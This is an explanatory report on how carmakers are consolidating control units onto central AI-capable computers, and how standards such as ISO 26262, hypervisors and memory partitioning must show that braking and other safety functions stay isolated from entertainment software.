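# Centralized AI Computers in Vehicles and the Loss of Isolation Between Safety-Critical Functions

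## From many control units to a central computer

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). Each one sits in its own housing, reads a few sensors, runs a program and controls a few motors, valves or lamps. The control unit for the brakes measures how fast each wheel turns and releases pressure when a wheel begins to lock. Another unit, behind the dashboard screen, plays music and draws maps. For decades, a software crash in the music player could do little to the brakes, because the two functions shared no hardware except the battery and perhaps a data cable.

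Carmakers are now moving functions that used to run on separate control units onto a few powerful computers, some of which also run neural networks. The separate housings used to isolate these functions from each other. That isolation must now come from software, circuits inside the chip or backup hardware outside it, and the carmaker has to prove that the isolation works.

### Distributed units, domains and zones

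Software entered cars in the late 1970s to control the engine, especially its ignition. In *Engineering Automotive Software* (2007), Broy, Krüger and colleagues count roughly a dozen control units in those early designs, each with a few kilobytes of code and no connection to the others. To save wiring, manufacturers then introduced data buses, which are shared cables that carry messages between devices. Once control units could exchange data, engineers began to build functions that ran across several of them. By 2007 a premium car offered about 270 functions on about 70 embedded computers. Central locking alone could set the seats and mirrors to suit the key in use, lock the doors above a certain speed and unlock them after a crash. Separate control units therefore did not make functions fully independent, and Broy and colleagues already treat unintended interaction between features as a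 problem for the industry.

The number of units kept rising, to over 100 in some cars by the figure that Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles*, give in their review of the research. Engineers call this arrangement distributed, or federated. Three kinds of computer have since begun to replace it:

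- A domain controller takes over the functions of one area, such as driver assistance or the cockpit.
- A zone controller serves one part of the car, for instance the front left, and connects whatever sensors and actuators happen to be there.
- A central computer runs functions from several domains at once, usually with zone controllers around it.

Exterior lighting shows how domains differ from zones. In a car organized by domain, a single controller switches every lamp, so wires run from it to all four corners. In a zonal car, the nearest zone controller switches each lamp, so the wires are short. However, the software is more complicated because every zone controller has to handle lighting along with everything else nearby.

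Texas Instruments (2024) lists three ways to place control software in a zonal architecture: all on a central computer, split between the central computer and the zone controllers, or spread over several domain and zone controllers. A single central computer is attractive to carmakers, but fast control loops such as active suspension then depend on a network link that can add delay or fail.

### Four vehicle designs

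Rivian, an American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, reduced the number of control units in its R1 from 17, arranged by domain, to seven in the second generation. Vidya Rajagopalan, who leads electrical hardware at Rivian, explains the new arrangement in a Sonatus interview, *How is Rivian Reinventing Vehicle Architecture?* Three zone controllers run body functions, vehicle dynamics and thermal management. A fourth box holds both infotainment and driver assistance, and the remaining units manage the battery, vehicle access and the door handles. The total of 17 covers only units that Rivian designed itself, and the total of seven leaves out a few small ones. The airbags also keep their own control units and dedicated wires. In Popular Science's *How Rivian reduced electrical wiring by 1.6 miles and 44 pounds*, Rajagopalan says other manufacturers use 40 to 150 units per vehicle.

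BMW combines zones and domains in its Neue Klasse, the generation of cars that includes the new i3. According to BMW Group's *Four Superbrains for the Neue Klasse*, the wiring is divided into four zones (front, center, rear and roof), while the computing is divided by domain. One large computer handles driving dynamics, another automated driving, a third infotainment, and a fourth basic functions such as climate control and vehicle access. The design is highly consolidated, but entertainment and driving-dynamics software still run on different computers.

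The Leapmotor D19, a Chinese model that was entering production in January 2026, goes further. Qualcomm (2026), which makes its chips, describes one computer with two large processors that combines the cockpit, driver assistance, the network gateway and body controls such as doors, windows and lights. Qualcomm does not list brakes or steering among the combined functions.

General Motors plans to merge dozens of control units into one liquid-cooled computing core that coordinates propulsion, steering, braking, infotainment and safety functions, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028 (GM, 2025). Three zone units, which GM calls aggregators, translate sensor signals and relay commands but run no control logic. Motor1's *No More Fuses* gives a smaller number for the central computer itself, which takes over the work of 12 traditional modules and has at least one other module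 beside it.

### Why carmakers centralize

Much of the pressure to centralize comes from learned models, which are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A network that recognizes pedestrians in camera images performs more multiplications per frame than an ordinary control unit can handle. It needs an accelerator, often a graphics processing unit (GPU), which carries out thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images and later found that they also suit neural networks.

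Manufacturers state this hardware's capacity in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The driver-assistance computer in the second-generation R1 delivers 250 TOPS, ten times as much as its predecessor, and Rajagopalan told Sonatus that the newest models would use all of that and more. Fortune (2025) reported that Rivian then designed its own chip, rated at 1,600 TOPS, for R2 vehicles from late 2026. The 1,600 is a "sparse" rating, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. GM promises up to 35 times more AI computing power than before. Such hardware is expensive and runs hot, so a carmaker has good reason to buy one computer and share it across functions.

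Several AI models can already share the same hardware. Qualcomm says the D19's processor cores, GPU and dedicated neural-network accelerator can run a large AI model for the cockpit alongside a driving model that combines vision, language and action. Nakul Duggal, Qualcomm's head of automotive, presents shared hardware as an advantage for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act. In Gasgoo's *Cockpit-Driving Fusion, Qualcomm Unveils Another Major Move* (2026), he argues that software partners on such a platform can reach all the driver-assistance sensors as well as the microphones and displays, which would have been difficult with separate boxes.

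Wiring is the most visible saving. Rivian removed 1.6 miles (about 2.6 km) of wiring and 44 pounds (20 kg) from each R1, although part of the weight saving came from removing housings. BMW reports 600 meters less wiring and a harness 30% lighter than in its previous generation, and newmobility.news' *BMW’s new i3 cuts 600 meters of wiring with four central brains* (2026) gives the same figures for the i3. Tesla, which InsideEVs credits with bringing zonal design to market first, cut the Model 3's wiring by half. A lighter electric car travels farther on the same battery, and assembly workers have fewer connections to make.

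Cost used to favour small, separate units. Broy and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that saves 70 million euros by cutting one euro from each of 20 components while building 500,000 cars a year for seven years. Engineers therefore chose the cheapest adequate processor and tailored the code to fit it. That left no room for new functions and made the code hard to repair or move to another processor. This mattered less when a premium car carried about 100 megabytes of software. BMW Group now reports around 40 gigabytes and more than 500 million lines of code for the Neue Klasse, and at that size the effort of writing and maintaining software can outweigh a euro saved on hardware. Fewer units also cost less to buy. Rivian claims a 20% saving in material costs, and analysts quoted by IHS Markit expect a purely zonal design to remove 20–30% of a car's control units and their wiring.

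The last reason is the over-the-air update, a software change that the manufacturer sends to the car by radio. Updating a hundred units from many suppliers is awkward, because the carmaker often has only an outside description of what each unit does. With a few computers and its own software, a manufacturer can repair faults without a workshop visit and sell new features after delivery. In *Infineon on the shift from domain-based to zonal architecture* (Richardson, 2026), Paula Jones of the chipmaker Infineon adds that carmakers can reuse software across cheap and expensive models once they separate it from hardware. Infineon sells the chips for this, but carmakers act as if they agree. GM sent coordinated updates to 1.6 million vehicles in 2024 and expects its new platform to deliver ten times as many updates for new features.

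### How far deployment had got in 2026

Accounts of the market differ sharply depending on the speaker's interest. Anshuman Saxena, who runs driver-assistance products at Qualcomm, called designs with many units and domains "a thing of the past" at a company event in June 2026. But S&P Global's *Hitting the software wall*, also from 2026, reports that domain controllers are the dominant step so far and will probably remain the largest part of the industry for at least another decade. Zonal and central designs do not yet hold "any significant share of the market". S&P Global attributes this largely to the difficulty of building mixed-criticality systems, in which software of different safety importance runs on shared hardware.

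Cars already on sale give some support to Qualcomm's optimism. GII Research lists models from Arcfox, Buick and Nissan, on sale in China since October 2025, that run the cockpit and driver assistance on a single chip. Qualcomm told Gasgoo that carmakers had chosen this chip for nine models and its newer, more powerful chip family for 18, ten of which were in production or close to it. However, these figures count models, which can sell in small numbers. They also cover only screens and driver assistance, not braking.

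Volkswagen and GM have yet to launch their new architectures. Vimal (2026), in *Volkswagen selects NXP for SDV microcontrollers*, gives 2027 as the launch date for the first Volkswagen Group car on the company's zonal architecture, and GM's central computer is due in 2028. Most large carmakers appear to prefer a mixture of domain and zone controllers to a single central computer. DIGITIMES, citing suppliers, attributes this to heat, cost, limited access to the most advanced chips and the wider consequences of a design flaw. It expects the modular approach to dominate for five to seven years, a forecast similar to S&P Global's but over a shorter period.

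### What a separate box provided

Safety engineers describe the benefit of separate hardware with the term fault containment region: a part of a system outside which a fault within it cannot cause damage. A control unit in its own housing came close to being one without any special effort, because it had five things to itself:

- **A processor.** No other function could take its computing time, so engineers could establish how long a task might take by studying that one unit.
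- **Memory.** No other program could overwrite its data or delay its access to them.
- **A clock.** Digital circuits advance in step with a regular electrical pulse. If the pulse failed in one unit, the others continued.
- **A power supply.** All units drew on the car's battery, but each had its own regulator, and a failed regulator stopped one unit.
- **A narrow message interface.** Other units could affect it only through short messages in a fixed format. A message on the classic automotive bus, CAN, carries at most eight bytes of data.

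In *From a Federated to an Integrated Architecture for Dependable Embedded Systems* (2004), the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz describes what carmakers would gain and lose by replacing separate control units with an integrated architecture. They would need fewer nodes, sensors and wiring points, and functions would work together more easily. But errors would be more likely to spread from one function to another, diagnosis would be harder, and it would be less clear which supplier was responsible. Kopetz also says that a single chip is one fault containment region for physical faults, and that engineers cannot build two independent regions on the same piece of silicon. *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Control Paradigms*, a book on the same research, adds that more capable chips will not change this, because critical functions are spread over several places for dependability, not for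 lack of computing power.

Kopetz's design allowed some integration. Functions of different importance could share a node, each in a protected partition, but copies of a critical function had to sit on different nodes. He did not think that separate control units solved every problem, however. A faulty unit can still send a wrong message, and a healthy unit may act on it.

Suppose a carmaker moves entertainment and braking onto one system-on-chip (SoC), a chip that holds several processor cores, accelerators such as a GPU, and memory controllers. The brake program runs every few milliseconds, reads the wheel speeds and determines whether to release brake pressure. The entertainment software decodes video, draws a map and perhaps runs a speech model.

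In a central computer, the brake program no longer has a processor to itself. Designers can reserve some cores for it, but those cores may share caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) with the cores that decode video.

The brake program and the video player now share memory chips instead of each having its own. A circuit called the memory management unit can stop the video player from overwriting the brake program's data, but not from moving so much data that the brake program has to wait for its own. A correct brake command that arrives late can be as harmful as a wrong one. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) states that partitions on one platform still share caches, internal connections and memory, so the timing of each depends on the others.

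The separate clock and power supply usually disappear too. If the chip loses its main clock, supply voltage or cooling, both the video and the brake program stop. Software cannot protect against this because it runs on the same chip. A carmaker can recover some independence by placing a smaller processor with its own clock and supply on the same board. Central computers may well keep such a processor. Vimal (2026) reports in *Infineon, Qualcomm sign agreement for central vehicle computers* that Infineon and Qualcomm will develop a subsystem based on a microcontroller, a small self-contained processor, for Qualcomm's large automotive chips.

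In a car with separate control units, the entertainment unit might have received the vehicle's speed, to raise the volume on the motorway, but it had no physical means of reaching further into the brake unit. On a shared chip, the entertainment and braking programs can exchange data much faster through common memory. The interface between them stays narrow only if the designers restrict it, typically with a hypervisor, which is software that runs several operating systems on one chip and keeps them apart.

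## What freedom from interference requires

A carmaker that relies on a hypervisor to protect the brakes from entertainment software has to show that the hypervisor works. Most of the rules for doing so come from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. The standard deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the next edition, excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. The standard therefore covers a brake controller that stops responding, but not a camera that works as designed and cannot see through fog.

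### How a function gets its safety level

Engineers start from a malfunction in a driving situation, such as loss of braking on a motorway, and give it three ratings:

- Severity, from 1 to 3, measures how serious the injuries could be.
- Exposure, from 1 to 4, measures how often cars are in that situation.
- Controllability, from 1 to 3, measures how hard it would be for the driver or other road users to avoid the harm.

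A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) according to their sum. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM ("quality managed"), meaning ordinary quality control is enough. Loss of braking on a motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3, so it is ASIL D. Arteris' *Critical Safety Overview and Definitions* gives complete loss of braking as an example of D and a taillight malfunction as an example of A.

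Engineers first assign the level to a safety goal for the whole vehicle, such as not losing the brakes. They then break the goal down into requirements for systems, programs and chips, which inherit its level. One system can have goals at several levels. For example, a May 2026 standard for steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, sets five safety goals rated D or B, according to iTeh's *May 2026* (2026).

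A higher ASIL requires stricter development, review and testing, and hardware that detects more of its own faults. One measure of the hardware is the single-point fault metric, roughly the share of hardware failures that cannot violate a safety goal on their own. Arteris lists minimum targets of 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D.

Much of the proof consists of documents. In China, three new mandatory standards for emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving require a review of these documents for market approval, alongside track and road tests. In *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026), chip safety specialist Xi Wenxia reasons that a road test shows how the vehicle behaves but cannot reproduce all the ways a chip can fail internally. The new standards contain no clauses on chips, but chips inherit the requirements, typically at ASIL B to D.

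### Mixed levels on one computer

When software of different levels shares a computer, ISO 26262 by default applies the highest level to all of it. A program may keep a lower level only if the developer provides evidence that it cannot interfere with any program of a higher level. The standard defines freedom from interference as the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, the failure of one element causes another to fail. The brake program must be free from interference by the video player, but the reverse is not required.

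TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* describes a control unit with 150 software components and more than 1,000 connections among them. Only 14 of the components are relevant to safety, at ASIL B, but without evidence of freedom from interference, the developer would have to bring the other 136 up to ASIL B as well. On a central computer that runs both braking and infotainment, the same rule would require the navigation system, the web browser and the operating system under them to meet ASIL D. No carmaker could realistically do that, so consolidation depends on evidence of freedom from interference.

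Developers usually provide the separation with partitions, which are protected shares of memory, devices or processor time. ISO 26262 attaches conditions to them:

- Resources that partitions still share must not become a path for interference.
- The software that enforces the partitions must meet at least the highest level among the programs it separates.
- At ASIL D, dedicated hardware or something equivalent must support the partitioning.
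- Developers must test the partitioning when they integrate the software.

TASKING explains that the last condition is harder to meet than it looks because one partition must never be able to change another's memory. A test can show that the system blocked a particular attempt, but engineers may not have thought to test every route. TASKING also points out that the standard requires freedom from interference only between different levels, so two ASIL B programs may share a partition, and a fault in one can bring down both. TASKING sells a tool that searches for such gaps and so has an interest in stressing them, but they follow from the text of the standard.

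### Three kinds of interference

ISO 26262 sorts interference between programs into three kinds: timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information.

Timing interference occurs when a fault in one program stops another from running on time. *Classic and Adaptive AUTOSAR in MILS terms* summarizes the causes listed in the standard, which include deadlock, in which two programs wait for each other forever, and livelock, in which they keep reacting to each other without making progress. Other causes are incorrect allocation of processor time and incorrect synchronization between programs. For example, a map program might lock a shared storage device and then crash without releasing it. If the brake program needs the same device, it waits indefinitely and misses its deadline.

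Memory interference occurs when one program changes data or code that belongs to another. For example, a video player might write past the end of its own memory and overwrite the latest wheel speed. The brake program, though working correctly, then uses the wrong speed and fails to detect that a wheel is locking.

The third kind concerns messages. A sender or a faulty channel can lose, delay or repeat a message, insert one that no component sent, or block the channel for other components. For example, if the gateway keeps repeating an old radar measurement of the distance to the car ahead, the cruise control holds its speed while that car brakes.

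The difficulty of excluding these faults depends on the underlying software. AUTOSAR, a software architecture shared by carmakers and suppliers, has a Classic form for small control units, where developers fix the programs and their schedule in advance. Its Adaptive form is for powerful computers that start and update applications while the system is running. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) describes robust mechanisms for preventing interference in the Classic form but significant difficulties in the Adaptive form, which central computers need. Multicore chips further complicate timing, and aviation regulators have separate guidance for them.

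### Common causes and dependent failure analysis

Freedom from interference rules out failures that spread from one element to another. It does not rule out a single event that makes both fail. For example, if the brake program and the video player share a clock, losing that clock stops both, even if the partitions between them are perfect. This is a common-cause failure, not interference, because neither program caused the other to fail.

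Independence is stronger than freedom from interference because it requires the absence of both cascading and common-cause failures. ISO 26262 calls both types dependent failures, meaning that the probability of two elements failing together is not simply the product of their separate probabilities. Two brake channels that back each other up need independence. A video player running alongside a brake program needs only freedom from interference, since nobody relies on the video player to take over braking.

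Engineers look for both types with a dependent failure analysis. They list everything two elements share or exchange, check each item for a single fault that could defeat the separation, and add a countermeasure where they find one. Typical items are clocks, power supplies, memories, temperature, software libraries and development tools.

Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* works through a chip that carries video from two cameras. The forward camera informs decisions about braking and steering and has an ASIL B requirement. The rear camera helps with parking and is QM. If the rear channel fails and disturbs the forward one, the car may lose an input that it needs for braking. The company describes three remedies:

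- Designers can separate the channels physically on the chip, each with its own clock, power supply and memory. This is the most effective option and the most expensive, and usually only a new chip design allows it.
- The chip can detect faults in the rear channel and switch that channel off. This works only if the designers gave the rear channel the same ASIL-grade diagnostics as the forward one.
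- The wider system can check the forward video along its whole path from camera to processor, and move to a safe state when it detects corruption.

The first remedy prevents the failure, while the other two limit its effects. Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* (2022) describes a processor family that makes extensive use of the first remedy. A small safety processor on the main chip has its own voltage, clock and reset, and can keep running when the rest of the chip crashes. Texas Instruments says it has a high degree of freedom from interference, a narrower claim than independence. Kopetz's objection still applies, because both processors are on one piece of silicon.

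### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Independence matters most in ASIL decomposition, which lets a carmaker meet a strict requirement with two elements that each meet a less strict one. For example, the requirement that a car must never brake hard without reason might carry ASIL D. One program decides from camera and radar data when to brake. A second program, written separately and running on another processor, blocks the command unless it also finds an obstacle. The car now brakes without reason only if both programs fail, so each can carry the requirement at ASIL B. Engineers write these levels as B(D), with the original level in brackets.

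The standard also permits splitting D into C(D) and A(D), or into D(D) and QM(D). If QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, the parts always add up to the original. The split into D(D) and QM(D) is attractive for complex software because a component with no safety rating can do the difficult work while a simpler ASIL D component checks it.

Decomposition lets engineers develop each part to less strict requirements, but the targets for random hardware failures and the integration testing of the two parts stay at the level of the original goal. The split can also make another hazard worse. In the braking example, either program can prevent a necessary stop as well as a false one, and the carmaker has to analyse the danger of a missed stop separately.

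If the two elements are not sufficiently independent, both must meet ASIL D. Sharing even a few parts can compromise their independence. A reader of the Analog Devices article asked about a battery monitor in which two ASIL C measurements support one ASIL D goal but pass through the same signal switch and power regulator. By the logic of decomposition, a shared part that can make both measurements fail must itself meet ASIL D.

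Suppliers and carmakers already argue over who must prove all this. Chipmakers usually develop a chip without a particular car in mind and publish the assumptions under which its safety figures hold. According to the chipmaker Novosense, in the article by 董, the most common dispute arises when a customer puts a chip rated for ASIL C into an ASIL D controller. This can be acceptable if the customer supplies the decomposition or the extra safety mechanisms, with evidence. In a less obvious case, the figures in the chip's safety manual depend on an external watchdog, a separate chip that raises an alarm when the processor stops responding. Those figures no longer apply if the customer relies on the processor's internal watchdog instead.

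### What a shared cause does to redundancy

A short calculation shows why independence deserves this much effort. Suppose that two brake channels back each other up and that each fails once in 1,000 demands, so p = 0.001. If the channels are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

p² = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that strike both channels together. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. The chance of a double failure is then the chance of a shared failure plus the chance that two separate failures coincide:

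βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.0000509.

That is about 5.1 in 100,000, some 51 times the figure for independent channels. Almost all of it comes from the first term.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Double failures per million demands | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 × |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 2 × |
| 1% | 11.0 | 11 × |
| 5% | 50.9 | 51 × |
| 10% | 100.8 | 101 × |

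Even when only one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, the risk that both channels fail is twice what it would be if they were independent. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of more reliable channels. If engineers halve the failure rate of each channel, the risk of a double failure falls to a quarter when the channels are independent, but only to about half when 5% of failures have a shared cause (β = 5%).

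The model's weak point is β. Engineers can estimate it for hardware from experience with similar equipment and from how well the channels are separated. They have much less evidence for software, where two teams may make the same mistake because they worked from the same flawed specification, or for neural networks, whose errors may coincide because they learned from similar data. ISO 26262 relies mainly on qualitative argument for dependent failures.

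### What the AI standards add

A neural network can be dangerous without malfunctioning. A network that detects pedestrians may miss someone in an unusual costume even though the chip and code are working correctly and the stored weights are intact. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such "functional insufficiencies" in systems that use sensors to perceive their surroundings. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes the two standards in the same way and cites a survey by Salay and Czarnecki of the gaps in applying ISO 26262 to machine learning.

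ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to AI. It also covers cases outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It sets no detailed requirements for an acceptable model, on the grounds that applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Each project must instead build an assurance argument, a structured case that links the safety claim to evidence about the training data, tests, design and the system's behaviour on the road.

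Developers first derive requirements for the model from what the function must do, the safety requirements of the surrounding system, a definition of the inputs the model should handle, and weaknesses that appear in use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies this to a module that detects whether an automated car is still inside the area where it may drive itself. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, stresses that the process is iterative, because what developers learn about the model can force changes to the safety concept of the surrounding system.

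ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a more general technical report on AI and functional safety for all industries. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical adoption of it. The report sorts AI along two axes. The first is how far existing methods can establish that the technology is safe:

- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards cover part of the problem, and additional methods can cover the rest.
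- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

Parts of a single component can belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

The second axis is how the system uses the AI. Level A is AI inside a safety-related system, level B is AI that helps develop one, and level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. Level D is AI that has no effect on the safety function because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", and the report gives a hypervisor as an example. At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for any class, even for a model that keeps learning in use.

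An in-car voice assistant would ideally be at level D. But the carmaker can place it there only after showing that the segregation works, so the classification assumes effective segregation, which is in doubt on a shared chip. ISO/PAS 8800 does not provide a way to show this for a large entertainment model with no safety requirements, because it applies to AI that has them. For such a model, the evidence has to come from the coexistence rules of ISO 26262.

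### Revisions under way in 2026

Both frameworks are under revision. The successor to TR 5469 is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. Unlike a technical report, which can only inform, a technical specification can set requirements. The first part will set them for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI, and for AI as a development tool, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

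The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. A 12-week ballot on the drafts of Part 8 and the guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* opened on 14 October 2026 and runs into January 2027. UL Solutions' *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, with changes to adapt the software part to machine learning, guidance on training data and alignment with ISO/PAS 8800. The draft scope still excludes nominal performance. Measures of AI safety are at an earlier stage. Work on a report about methods and metrics for road vehicles began only in June 2026, according to the date in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

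### Interference from a component without a full specification

ISO 26262 defines interference in terms of failure, which is a departure from intended behaviour. Engineers can write down the intended behaviour of a brake controller, but nobody can completely describe what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a network on examples instead. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as a "safety function" depends on the specification.

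The lack of a specification matters less for timing and memory, because engineers can limit how long a network runs and where it can write without knowing what it should compute. They can assume that it never stops running and overwrites all the memory it can reach, and then show that the partition still holds. A component without a specification can pass this test if the limits on it are specified. The argument fails where a chip offers no firm limit, as with some shared caches and memory connections.

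The information-exchange faults listed in ISO 26262 are lost, late, repeated or inserted messages, and engineers can check for all of them without understanding the content. But suppose a neural network reports a pedestrian on an empty road. The message arrives once, on time and undamaged, so it passes these checks. The braking software responds as it should, and the car stops hard in front of a lorry. One element has led another into a dangerous action, but neither malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262, so a dependent failure analysis that looks only for malfunctions could miss the case. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover it as an insufficiency of the neural network.

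Carmakers can specify what the braking software may accept, since they cannot fully specify what the network will produce. A checker might reject an obstacle that appears from nowhere, moves impossibly fast or does not show up on radar. TR 5469 includes such supervision functions, and ISO 26262 allows for them through the split into QM(D) and D(D). However, a false pedestrian with a plausible position and speed passes every simple rule. To recognize the mistake, a checker would need to perceive the road about as well as the network it is checking.

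## Separating memory, devices and messages

Aircraft makers moved several functions onto shared computers before carmakers did, and much of the theory of partitioning comes from their work.

### Partitioning in aircraft

On older airliners, each function had its own computer. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), the computer scientist John Rushby counts as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large airliner. A single faulty processor could prevent takeoff, because no other function's processor could take over its work. Separation also reduced safety. The autopilot controlled pitch and the autothrottle controlled engine thrust, with no coordination between them. Because pitch and thrust affect each other, the two systems kept disturbing each other, especially in turbulence.

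Integrated modular avionics replaces these computers with shared ones that run several functions in partitions. ARINC 653, an industry standard from the late 1990s, defines how programs on such a computer call its operating system. Engineers fix in advance each partition's memory, its windows of processor time and the ports it may use for messages. A program written to the standard can run on another supplier's computer with few changes. Rushby points out that the standard covers only the mechanics of these calls, so the designers of each function still have to work out how that function survives hardware faults.

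He also proposes a benchmark for separation, the Gold Standard. A partitioned system should contain faults as well as an ideal system would, where every partition has its own processor and devices and every message between partitions has its own line. Under a second version, which is easier to test, software in one partition "must be unaffected by the software in other partitions". If a shared computer meets this requirement, a supplier can test a brake program on it with the other partitions empty, and the program will behave the same once they are full. This version needs an exception for intended messages, since a brake program should react to a request to slow down.

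The benchmark covers faults that spread between equally critical functions, but not failure of the processor, because a function with its own computer would face that risk too. ISO 26262 lets two ASIL B programs share a partition, but Rushby advises partitioning even between functions of the same level, because a program can damage another while still working normally itself. By his account, the Soviet Union lost the Phobos 1 probe when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

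### One stray write, step by step

Chips enforce memory partitions with lookup tables. A program uses virtual addresses, and the memory management unit (MMU), a circuit attached to each processor core, uses the tables to convert them into physical addresses in the memory chips. The tables map memory in blocks called pages, often of 4,096 bytes. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) describes how Arm processors, which are common in cars, add a second stage of conversion for hypervisors.

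The video player from the earlier example again writes past the end of its memory towards the latest wheel speeds. This time, it runs under Linux in the entertainment partition, and the wheel speeds are in the brake partition's memory.

1. The core tries to write to the stray address, and the MMU looks it up in the first table, which Linux maintains. If the page does not belong to the player, the MMU refuses the write and Linux normally shuts the player down.
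2. If Linux is faulty as well, its table may direct the write towards the page that holds the wheel speeds. The MMU then consults the second table, which only the hypervisor can change. This table has entries only for the entertainment partition's own pages.
3. The MMU finds no entry, so the core abandons the write and switches to the hypervisor. The wheel speeds stay as they were.
4. The hypervisor stops or restarts the entertainment partition. The brake program keeps running on its own core.

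The MMU checks only accesses by processor cores. Video decoders, network adapters and GPUs usually read and write memory directly, because passing every byte through a core would be slow. If the player gives the decoder the wrong destination for a finished frame, the write bypasses the MMU, and another circuit, the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU, or SMMU on Arm chips), has to stop it. The IOMMU sits between the devices and memory, identifies the device making each access, and applies the table of the partition that owns that device. The hypervisor sets these tables too.

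Without an IOMMU, the frame could overwrite the wheel speeds even if every MMU table were correct. In 1999, Rushby proposed cutting or hard-wiring some of a device's address lines so that it could reach only one partition's memory. An IOMMU restricts a device's memory access more flexibly, but its lookups can cause delays.

Both circuits enforce whatever the tables contain, so if an engineer mistakenly assigns the wheel-speed page to both partitions, the hardware will permit the stray write. Radiation can also flip a bit in the MMU, and Rushby warns that one partition could then repeatedly access another's memory.

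*VOSYSmonitor, a TrustZone-based Hypervisor for ISO 26262 Mixed-critical System*, by Lucas, Chappuis and colleagues, describes a thin layer of software, developed to ASIL C, that runs a safety-critical operating system next to Linux on one Arm chip. At regular intervals, VOSYSmonitor checks that its own code has not changed and that Linux still has no access to the critical side's memory and devices. These checks run on a different core from the critical software so that they do not delay it. A fault can still cause damage between checks, so the interval has to be short enough for the function at risk.

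Devices are harder to divide than memory. Software controls a device by writing to registers that have memory addresses, so a hypervisor can give a whole device to one partition through the same tables it uses for memory. But Martins and Pinto point out that the clock, reset and power controls of several devices may lie on the same page. A partition allowed to reset its own display might then also be able to reset the circuit that reads the wheel sensors. The hypervisor can check each request instead, but it then needs extra drivers that every partition depends on.

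Rushby would put such checks in a separate partition to keep the kernel simple. He gives the example of the Clementine spacecraft, which was lost after faulty software sent garbage over an unchecked data bus and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

### How much code the separation depends on

A fault in the hypervisor can defeat all these protections, and showing that the hypervisor meets the required ASIL takes more work the more code it contains. Rushby compares two designs. In the first, partitions run on top of a full operating system, and their separation depends on much of that system's code. In the second, a minimal kernel separates the partitions, and each partition has its own operating-system services.

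Linux containers follow the first design. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and restricts its access to the rest of the machine. However, all containers on a machine share one Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code, and a fault in the kernel can affect every container.

Static-partitioning hypervisors follow the second design and leave out most of what a data-center hypervisor does. They assign each core, block of memory and device to one partition when engineers build the software or when the computer starts. The assignment stays fixed, so they need no scheduler. This approach leaves hardware idle because it assumes that the computer has more capacity than its programs require, as *Static Hardware Partitioning on RISC-V* (2022) acknowledges.

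A separation kernel is a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart and permits only the communication specified in its configuration. The open-source kernel seL4 can serve as one. To run guest systems such as Linux, it needs an additional program, called a virtual machine monitor, for each guest.

Martins and Pinto counted the lines of code in four open-source systems that they had set up for static partitioning:

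| System | Lines in the shared core | Additional code | Partitions that depend on the additional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | 8,423 | None | – |
| Jailhouse | 9,929 | A driver of 2,180 lines and a Linux system | Arguably all |
| seL4 | 14,758 | A virtual machine monitor of 40,223 lines | Only the one it manages |
| Xen | 67,342 | None in this setup | – |

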